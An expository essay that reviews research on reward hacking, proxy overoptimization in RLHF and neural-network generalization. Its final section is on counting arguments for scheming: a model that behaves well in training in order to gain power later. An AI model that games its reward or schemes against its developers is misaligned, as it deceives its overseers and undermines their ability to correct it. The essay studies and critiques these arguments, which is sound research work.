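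Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system raises the first two together at the expense of the other two, the total climbs to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14 when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

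Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, every continuous proxy that omits an attribute leads to this kind of loss. Fully optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever optimization algorithm is used.

The first condition is that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, for every level of utility.) The condition fails if two attributes share a budget of 10 and utility is their sum, because an optimizer can move any amount from the attribute it ignores to the one it measures without changing utility. It holds if utility is instead −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, where each further gain in an attribute adds less utility and each further loss removes more. Utility is then about −0.06 when x and y are both 5, but about −1,024 when x is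 20 and y is −10.

The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the recommendation example, I assumed that none can fall below zero, which limits the damage. If all four attributes had started at 1, for a total of 4, the same proxy would have left people much better off, with a total of about 14.

The theorem doesn't establish how common such proxies are, and the answer depends on whether we count all possible proxies or only the ones people use. If a proxy is a set of weights on the four attributes, one that omits an attribute gives it a weight of exactly zero. Such proxies have zero volume and form a nowhere dense set, like the goals that left out the fourth good in the previous section. A proxy that gave diversity and well-being half the weight of the other two would end at about 19 out of 20. But designers leave out whatever they can't measure or didn't think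 of, so a class with zero volume could include nearly every proxy that people use.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimization does help if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, or if people update the proxy often enough and the system doesn't waste resources. Holding an attribute constant is difficult when nobody has listed it, so updating the proxy looks more practical, provided that the system doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

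### A pair of policies in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider errors of any kind, not just omissions. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

An unhackable proxy is uninteresting if it is trivial, giving every policy the same reward, or if it is equivalent to the true reward, ranking all policies in the same order. According to their Theorem 1, no other unhackable proxies exist if the set of policies contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities.

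A version of their cleaning robot example shows how much depends on the set of policies. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. If the robot can only clean each room or skip it, it has eight possible plans, whose true rewards all differ by at least 0.5. Any proxy that gets each room's reward right to within 0.16 ranks all eight correctly, so a whole range of proxies is safe.

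Now suppose the robot can clean each room with any probability, and the proxy values the kitchen at 2.1 instead of 2. A policy that cleans the kitchen half the time and no other room has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.05. A policy that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom 2% of the time has a true and proxy reward of 1.03. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it is hackable.

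The same thing happens in general because expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Inside an open set, the agent can adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction. Unless the two rewards point in exactly the same direction, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

Almost all reward functions are therefore hackable with respect to a given true reward, except in the simplest environments, and so is a generic one. If "most" refers to cardinality, hackable proxies are not a majority, because a true reward has as many equivalent proxies as hackable ones. When the rewards rank only the robot's eight plans, neither hackable nor unhackable proxies are generic, because each group contains an open set.

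This is nearly as strong as a claim about proxies can be, but it is only a claim that certain policies exist. The robot that maximizes the faulty proxy cleans all three rooms every time, which also maximizes the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is often harmless, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change.

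The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, because the set of nearly optimal policies also contains an open set. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition as too restrictive and argues that a good definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward. The kitchen proxy would pass by that standard.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues claimed that a non-trivial, inequivalent, unhackable proxy exists whenever at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one line. This rules out sets of only two policies. If the true reward ranks one of the two above the other, a non-trivial proxy must either give the same ranking, which makes it equivalent, or reverse it, which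 makes it hackable. The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets in that case.

### How often the true reward drops

Whether an agent reaches a bad policy depends on the path it takes during optimization. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and checked whether the true reward ended up below its earlier peak.

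In 19.3% of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward dropped as optimization of the proxy increased. They call the effect pervasive, and it appeared in many kinds of environment, but in well under half of the experiments. The figure also depends on how they sampled environments and proxies, and it includes drops of any size. The other 80.7% of proxies were not necessarily good, because the true reward can stall at a low level without dropping.

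Skalse and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. This is a majority, but only of the settings those researchers picked.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain why the true reward can rise and then fall. Imagine a hiker who wants to go north but has been told to go as far as possible in a direction 60 degrees east of north. Every ten metres she walks takes her five metres north. Then she meets a fence that runs 30 degrees south of east. Following it still takes her further in the instructed direction, but also five metres south for every ten she walks. In their model, the fence is the limit on what policies can achieve, and the angle between north and the instructed direction measures how wrong the proxy is.

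Karwowski and colleagues prove that if developers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can be sure of avoiding a drop in the true reward by stopping when progress on the proxy becomes too slow. In the open, the hiker gains ten metres in the instructed direction for every ten she walks, but along the fence she gains only five. For an angle of up to 60 degrees, she should stop when she gains less than about 8.7 metres in ten, so she should stop when she reaches the fence.

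This rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it reduced the average reward by between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. A hiker who really wanted to go 30 degrees south of east would also be 60 degrees off her instructions, but the fence would lead her in exactly the right direction. The rule would make her stop too, because it guards against the worst case.

In some environments, optimizing a slightly wrong proxy is disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one where an agent earns a large reward M for reaching a goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for a state that is only a means to the goal. If M is 1,000 and each attempt takes about 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 1 per step in proxy reward, while staying at the intermediate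 state earns 50, so an agent that maximizes the average proxy reward stays there. One constructed example can't show what share of slightly wrong proxies are disastrous.

### The best of a million

Optimization pressure matters even without fences or awkward environments. Suppose an optimizer scores a set of options and picks the one with the highest score. Each option's true value follows a standard normal distribution, and its score is that value plus an independent error with the same variance. Across all options, scores and values have a correlation of about 0.71.

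If the errors are also normal, the amount by which a score exceeds the average is, on average, half value and half error. This follows from a formula for normal errors derived in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The highest of a million scores averages about 6.9, so the value of the option with that score averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The most valuable of the million options would average about 4.9.

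Now suppose the errors have the same variance but a heavy tail, so extreme errors are much more common. The table uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example.

| Options searched | Winner's average value, normal error | Winner's average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

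The two proxies are about equally good for choosing among ten options, but among a million, the one with heavy-tailed errors is hardly better than picking at random. The largest of a million such errors is usually more than 50 standard deviations, while no option's value is likely to be much above 5, so the winner is almost always an ordinary option with an enormous error. A test on typical options could easily miss the problem, since both proxies have the same correlation with value.

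*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns, assuming the error is independent of value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, raising the required score eventually brings the expected value back to the average. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as the required score rises.

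El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several more combinations, again assuming independent errors. A power law has a very heavy tail, because the chance of exceeding a large number x shrinks only as fast as a fixed power of 1/x.

| True value | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | Value rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Value keeps rising |
| Uniform | Power law | Value rises, then falls back to the average |
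| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide to value |

They estimate how selective an optimizer can safely be when value is uniformly distributed and error follows a power law. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, the optimizer should take at least roughly the top half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, it can take just the top 14%, and to take just the top 1% it needs a correlation of 0.99995.

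In all of these cases, the worst result is an average option. That would be disappointing, but it would be disastrous only if average options are disastrous, as a random arrangement of the universe's matter would be. The result can be worse than average only if the error depends on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. In that case, the expected value of the selected option falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

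They also simulate a recommendation system that underestimates how much its suggestions change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the system's estimate of user satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest estimate scored 986 on actual satisfaction, less than 2% of the best available score of 56,539. They chose the simulation's settings and call the example suggestive, not compelling.

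Whether most proxies fail under extreme optimization depends on the tails of their errors and on how those errors relate to value. We can't determine either factor by counting proxies or by measuring their correlation with value across typical options.

### A penalty for straying

Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the scores, they usually add a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old.

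This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model has a 1/t³ chance of producing an answer that scores above t, and so a one in 10¹⁸ chance of scoring above a million. If a new model produces answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by more than 10. Its divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003, compared with about 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers. If the high scores come from errors, the answers are no better than before.

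Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies always exist when the original model's scores have a heavy tail. As with hackability, this doesn't mean that training will find one, and they say the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, using 30,000 random strings in one test and 16,000 strings generated by a language model in another. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. They couldn't search every possible string, and two reward models are a very small sample.

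Even if a proxy's errors are light-tailed, strong optimization may not keep raising the true value if the errors depend on that value. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exactly right for very good and very bad answers, but has large, normally distributed errors for answers within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. They say the expected value approaches the average, 0, as optimization increases. It in fact approaches 1, one standard deviation above average, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a given high score. Either way, more optimization can't raise the expected value above one standard deviation.

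### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already measured what happens when language models are optimized against a proxy. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the true objective. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

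As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. When the optimizer picked the best of n answers, the change in the gold score fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d).

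In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the score peaked when picking the best of 1,000 answers, it would return to its starting level when picking the best of about 50 billion. Optimization could therefore go well past the peak and still leave the score higher than it started, though nobody has tested the formula that far.

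Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores and less overoptimization. Larger language models did not overoptimize more against the same proxy. In these experiments, penalizing a model for straying from its original behavior had only the same effect as stopping training early.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depend on value, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

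*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that training on human preferences without a separate reward model produces similar curves, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. It adds that earlier studies often take the proxy as given and don't examine how much optimization a particular set of preference data can support.

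Developers who can measure the true objective can stop optimizing near its peak, so a later fall does no harm. The gold model gave Gao and colleagues a perfect measure of their true objective. Developers have no such measure, and human judgements are themselves a proxy. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

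These experiments used language models from the GPT-3 series, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from the results. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might break down for models capable of it. The share of current frontier models' runs that end in reward hacking is a separate quantity, which researchers have to measure on those models and their training tasks.

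## Overfitting: a count and a volume that disagree

Training can go wrong even when developers reward exactly what they want, because the training data covers only a finite number of cases. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. If it also does well on new ones, it generalizes.

Before deep learning, many researchers expected any model with more adjustable parameters than training examples to overfit. They reasoned that far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize. This "most" argument has the same form as arguments that count the goals compatible with an agent's training. But researchers can check the prediction about overfitting by training networks and testing them on new data, and it is often false.

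### Seven bits

A function that takes seven bits and returns one bit has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. It can give either answer to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose the true rule is "return the first bit" and a network trains on 64 of the 128 inputs. The training data fixes the answers for those inputs and leaves the other 64 open, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, fit the data perfectly.

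Exactly one of these functions gets every held-out input right. Another 64 make one error, and 2,016 make two. In total, 83,278,001 functions make at most six errors and so get at least 90% of the held-out inputs right. That is about 4.5 in every trillion functions that fit. About 97% of the functions that fit get between 24 and 40 of the 64 held-out inputs right, much as random guessing would. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits, networks would almost never generalize.

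The count is even more lopsided for larger problems. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applies it to four-digit addition, which has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Of the functions that fit a training set of 992 problems, roughly one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the remaining problems right. Networks trained on those 992 problems still generalized, and the essay uses this as an analogy against a similar count of deceptive AI systems.

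Neural networks can represent functions that overfit, so an inability to represent them can't explain why networks generalize. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) recounts that an image network reached perfect training accuracy on a standard set of small photographs whether the labels were real or random. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorized them. The same kind of network generalized when it was trained on real labels.

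Overfitting solutions exist for real labels too. Huang and colleagues (2020) found some by rewarding networks for doing badly on a second set of images. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of new images right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network with 98.5% accuracy, and some of the poisoned networks had weights quite close to that network's.

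### Functions and the weights behind them

Training selects a function indirectly, by adjusting the network's weights, and many different weight settings can produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from each weight setting to the function it produces. Choosing weight settings uniformly at random can produce some functions far more often than others.

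Suppose a network has 20 weights, each either 0 or 1, so it has about a million possible settings. One simple function fits the data, and the network produces it whenever five of the weights have particular values. Those five switch off the part of the network that contains the other 15, which can then take any values, so 32,768 settings produce this function. Another 1,000 functions fit the data but overfit, and only one setting produces each of them. The overfitting functions outnumber the simple one 1,000 to 1, but 97% of the settings that fit the data produce the simple function.

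If there were 100,000 overfitting functions instead, the simple one would have only about 25% of the settings. Redundancy gives each simple function an advantage, but it has to be large enough to make up for how few simple functions there are. In the seven-bit example, functions with more than six errors outnumber the rest by about 220 billion to one. For the rest to have half the volume, each must have, on average, about 220 billion times as much volume as a function with more than six errors.

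The table assumes a network large enough to compute any seven-bit function.

| Reading | What we compare | Which kind is the majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | Functions that fit | Overfitting, by a huge margin |
| Cardinality | Real-valued weight settings that fit | Neither |
| Measure | Volume of the weight settings that fit | Depends on the network and the measure, and can be generalizing |
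| Genericity | Real-valued weight settings that fit | Neither |
| Typicality | Either functions or weight settings | Depends on which measure has an independent defence |

Unless an output is exactly on the border between 0 and 1, small changes to real-valued weights don't change any of the 128 answers. Each kind of network therefore includes an open set of weight settings. Such sets all have the same cardinality and none is meager, so neither kind is a majority in the second and fourth rows.

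If each weight can take only two values, though, there are finitely many settings, and counting them gives the same answer as measuring their volume with every setting weighted equally. So the disagreement comes from what we treat as a separate possibility, as with the dreams in Thorstad's Dreamland, rather than from the choice between counting and measuring.

### How strong is the bias?

The 2018 paper draws on a theory which predicts that, if a network is biased towards simple functions, the probability of a function falls exponentially as its complexity rises. The theory doesn't prove that a given network has this bias, so researchers have to check.

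In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues studied functions that take seven bits and return one. They drew 100 million random weight settings for ten-layer networks and ranked the resulting functions by how often each came up. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the chance of any function coming up twice would be less than one in 10²². They found a strong bias towards simple functions. One of their measures of complexity depends on how well the list of a function's 128 outputs compresses. For example, the outputs of "return the first bit" can be listed as 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well.

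A random network can still be likely to produce a complex function, even if every complex function is less likely than every simple one. Suppose the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also makes any single function four times less likely, the total probability of all functions at a given complexity halves with each bit, and simple functions get most of the probability. But if each extra bit makes a function only 1.5 times less likely, the total rises by a third with each bit. After ten bits, the total is almost 18 times as large.

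Mingard and colleagues found both patterns. When they drew the weights from a much wider distribution, the networks became "chaotic", meaning that small changes to the input can change the output completely. A given simple function was still typically much more likely than a given complex one, but there were so many more complex functions that together they had most of the probability. Both distributions were bell curves centred on zero, so whether simple functions take up most of the volume of weight space can depend on the width of the curve used to measure it.

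### Guessing until a network fits

Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of examples. According to Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), many researchers believe that networks generalize because gradient-based training is itself biased towards solutions that do.

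In *Loss landscapes are all you need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't. They tested it with "guess and check", drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that got every training example right. Because this method never adjusts the weights, any generalization it achieves must come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from. They reported that these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD to a similar training loss.

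Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s, producing 2,000 networks for each method. The first row of the table gives the prediction from counting functions.

| How the network was chosen | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Evenly from all functions that fit | 50% |
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, with Chiang and colleagues' starting weights | 83.6% |
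| SGD, with standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues drew each starting weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. Weights that large make a network very confident, so once it gets every training example right, its training loss is already low and SGD almost stops. With standard starting weights, SGD keeps improving the network after that point. Guess and check does equally well with weights drawn either way, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change how these networks classify an image.

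This experiment supports both explanations. Even without a training algorithm, random networks that fit 16 images are right about 33 percentage points more often than the count of functions predicts. SGD adds another 13.5 points, raising accuracy from about 83% to more than 96%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check that already fit the data perfectly, and SGD almost always improved them. They conclude that networks as good as the ones SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data. Whether the volume hypothesis is true here depends on whether 83% accuracy counts as generalizing well.

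Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks, by adding units to each layer, improved generalization after SGD but made little difference to guess and check. Adding layers never helped guess and check and often made both methods worse, which they attribute to the architecture.

These results cover only training sets of at most 32 images, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. A random function gets 16 yes-or-no labels right once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion.

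### Six hundred images

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a technique from physics, to study larger training sets. The algorithm moves randomly through weight settings and records the training and test accuracy of each. Each visit to a combination of accuracies lowers the chance of returning to it, until the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often. The total reduction for each combination then shows how many weight settings have it.

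The experiments used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, and images from ten classes. The table gives results for the simplest of three architectures. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data, and "trained" is the average test accuracy after gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
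|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. They made 12 comparisons at each training-set size, one for each combination of three architectures, two datasets and two versions of gradient descent. The gap in accuracy shrank in all 12 from 30 to 300 images, but from 300 to 600 it shrank in eight and grew in four. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison, by 5 to 14 percentage points.

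The trend also depends on how we measure trained networks' advantage. In the digit results above, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage grew by this measure. In the clothing results, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These experiments are good evidence that random networks improve with more data, but weak evidence that they would eventually do as well as trained ones.

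Other studies using physics-based methods are more favourable to volume. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) trained a small network to tell apart points on a spiral, and found that the solutions with no training errors that took up the most volume did very well on new points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied larger training sets than Peleg and Hein could. Pakman and colleagues report that the 2026 study found that in many tasks, most networks by volume with low training loss do as well as those found by SGD, or better. In one of its examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

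*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports a case where the solution with more volume does worse on new examples. A network trained on a large dataset generally does better on new examples than one trained on a small part of it. Both can fit the small part, but among the weight settings that do, the solution from the small dataset occupies more volume. Extra data seems to help by ruling out this larger region, so that training has to reach a smaller and better one.

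### What happens in very large networks

Real networks are far too large for these methods, so some researchers have turned to proofs. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network in which the product of several weight matrices has to match a hidden matrix. The network is trained on a limited number of measurements of the hidden matrix, and in their experiments it gets 15 measurements of a matrix with 25 entries. The hidden matrix has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row, so a learner with a bias towards low rank can fill in the rest.

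They prove that as the layers get wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data. The product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve, so matching the 15 measurements gives no information about the ten dimensions they don't constrain. For a two-layer version, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent does generalize, given suitable measurements and small starting weights, so generalization in this setting comes from the training algorithm.

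Adding layers has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, like the hidden matrix, so guess and check tends toward perfect generalization as depth grows. If the hidden matrix were far from rank one, the same bias would lead to the wrong answer. The depth proof also rescales the weights in a way the width proof doesn't, so the two theorems use different measures as well as different network shapes.

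*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result for more realistic networks with real-valued weights. The proof draws the weights evenly from all settings that fit the data, and assumes that some much smaller network could also explain the data. The small network fits inside the large one in many ways. For example, a spare unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero hardly affects the output, whatever its incoming weights are. This is the same as the 20-weight example, except that with real numbers "exactly zero" has zero volume, so the proof has to show that the small network still works when all its weights change slightly.

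For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the error rate on new examples is at most about

w × d × W × D / n,

where n is the number of training examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the small network has a width of 10 and a depth of 3, and the large one has a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10. The large network has about nine million weights, but the top of the fraction is only 300,000. With 30 million examples, the limit on the error rate would be about 1%. With 16 examples, the formula gives no useful limit, so it doesn't conflict with Peleg and Hein's results.

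It doesn't conflict with Alexander and colleagues' theorem about width either, because the limit eventually becomes useless if n stays the same while W grows. In experiments with random solutions, Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference, while Pakman and colleagues found slightly better accuracy with wider networks in five of six cases.

Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, which the network has to memorize. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the error rate stays below roughly W × ε given enough data, where W is the network's width. For a width of 1,000, this bound is informative only if far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

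### The space around a single network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate something more local, the volume of weight space around one trained network in which networks behave almost identically to it. They move away from the trained network in random directions, measure how far they can go before its predictions change noticeably, and combine the distances into a volume.

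For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the chance of drawing a network this similar from the distribution of its starting weights is one in a number with 360 million zeros. Random guessing is therefore an impractical way to train language models. The volume hypothesis compares only networks that already fit the data, and those might all be about this rare, so the estimate doesn't count against it.

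The paper's two predictions were that networks that generalize better would have larger volumes around them and that the volume would tend to shrink during training. Both were broadly right. A poisoned image network ended training with a smaller volume around it than a normal one, though its volume was larger for much of training.

They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Their simplest method is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of the volume lies along a few directions in which the network barely changes, and sampling directions at random misses them. Their improved method gives higher estimates, but these may still be far too low.

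Even exact figures would give only the volume around one network, so they wouldn't settle whether good or bad networks have more volume in total. If the region around each good network is 1,000 times as large as the region around each bad one, but there are a million times as many bad ones, bad networks still have 1,000 times the total volume.

### Did the measure come first?

Goldstein's standard for typicality requires a measure that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon. The link between volume and generalization is older than the puzzle it now explains. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks surrounded by large regions of similar error generalize better. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) credits early work of this kind with the idea that good solutions lie in wide valleys and bad ones in narrow ravines.

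But when Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, researchers already knew that trained networks often generalize, so that fact can't count as a successful prediction. Researchers also hadn't settled on one measure. They have since used weights spread evenly over an interval, weights from bell curves of various widths, weights of 1 or −1, and weights rescaled so that their product has a fixed size.

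The best candidate is probably the distribution from which developers draw starting weights. Developers chose it because it keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers, not because it explains generalization. It also describes a real step in making a network. But developers presumably keep the starting distributions that lead to good networks, so its bias towards simple functions may be partly a result of that selection.

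This measure fails Goldstein's other condition, stationarity, because gradient descent doesn't preserve volume. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, it pulls widely spread starting points together, faster along steep directions than shallow ones. A region's share of the volume before training can therefore differ from the share of training runs that end there.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) defend a version of the claim that doesn't need stationarity. They present evidence that, among functions that fit the data, SGD finds each one roughly as often as random sampling would. Peleg and Hein reply that the approximation behind this requires infinitely wide networks. Scherlis and Belrose are sympathetic to the volume hypothesis, but think that training real networks probably doesn't sample exactly in proportion to volume. They prefer a weaker version in which volume determines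 which large region training ends up in, but not where in that region it stops.

Pakman and colleagues make the more basic objection that volume, as a foundation for explaining generalization, "is either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a network generalizes depends on the new examples as well as on the network and its training data. In the seven-bit example, for every function that fits the training data, another also fits but gives the opposite answer on every held-out input. If we average over all the ways the true rule could label the held-out inputs, every function gets exactly half of them right. So no measure over weights can favour generalization for every possible true rule.

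They think simplicity bias is the more basic fact, and we can define it without knowing the true rule. On this view, random networks that fit the data tend to compute simple functions, which generalize when the true rule is also simple. Suppose the true rule were "return the first bit" on the 64 training inputs and the opposite on the other 64. A network that learned to return the first bit would be right on every training input and wrong on every held-out one, even if that function took up nearly all the volume that fits the data.

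## Counting arguments for scheming

Two systems can behave identically in training, and on new examples of the same kind, for different reasons. One might value what its developers reward. The other might be scheming, which means behaving well in training so that it can gain power later and use it for some other goal. The schemer would give the same answers until it had a chance to act on its own goal, so good results in training don't show which kind of system the developers have.

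According to the counting argument for scheming, far more goals lead to good training behaviour through scheming than without it, so training will probably produce a schemer.

### Gold coins and paperclips

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets out the argument step by step, although he doesn't fully accept it. In his example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Four kinds of model could earn a high reward.

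| Kind of model | What it wants | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | Coins are its goal |
| Misgeneralized model | Something that closely tracks gold coins | Pursuing its goal brings in coins |
| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins earn reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything beyond this episode, such as paperclips over all time | Good behaviour helps it, or other AI systems, gain power later |

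A schemer must also understand how its developers are training it, and behaving well must be a good way for it to gain power. In the most common story, a model behaves well so that training won't change its goal, then pursues the goal once it has more freedom. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work, since training might keep changing the goal anyway.

What he calls the strict counting argument has four steps:

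1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals and still get a high reward, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. So, among models that get a high reward, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

The strict counting argument is better than the simple argument that most possible goals conflict with human welfare. Carlsmith compares the simple argument to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts don't work. The car argument ignores the people who arrange the parts. The strict counting argument allows for some selection, because it counts only the models that get a high reward, and its conclusion is that most of these are still schemers.

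Carlsmith puts "more" in quotation marks because, as he says in a footnote, the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, so the third step needs a measure rather than a count. He adds that a network on a real computer has finitely many possible weight settings, which would allow a literal count. But that would count weight settings rather than goals, and the two counts can give different results, as they do for overfitting.

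### From "more" to "probably"

Carlsmith has doubts about the fourth step. The step follows if training is equally likely to pick any of the models that get a high reward, or if we know so little about training that we should treat it that way. But training might favour one whole kind of model over another. Similarly, Bob may eat Mexican food every week because he prefers it, even if his city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

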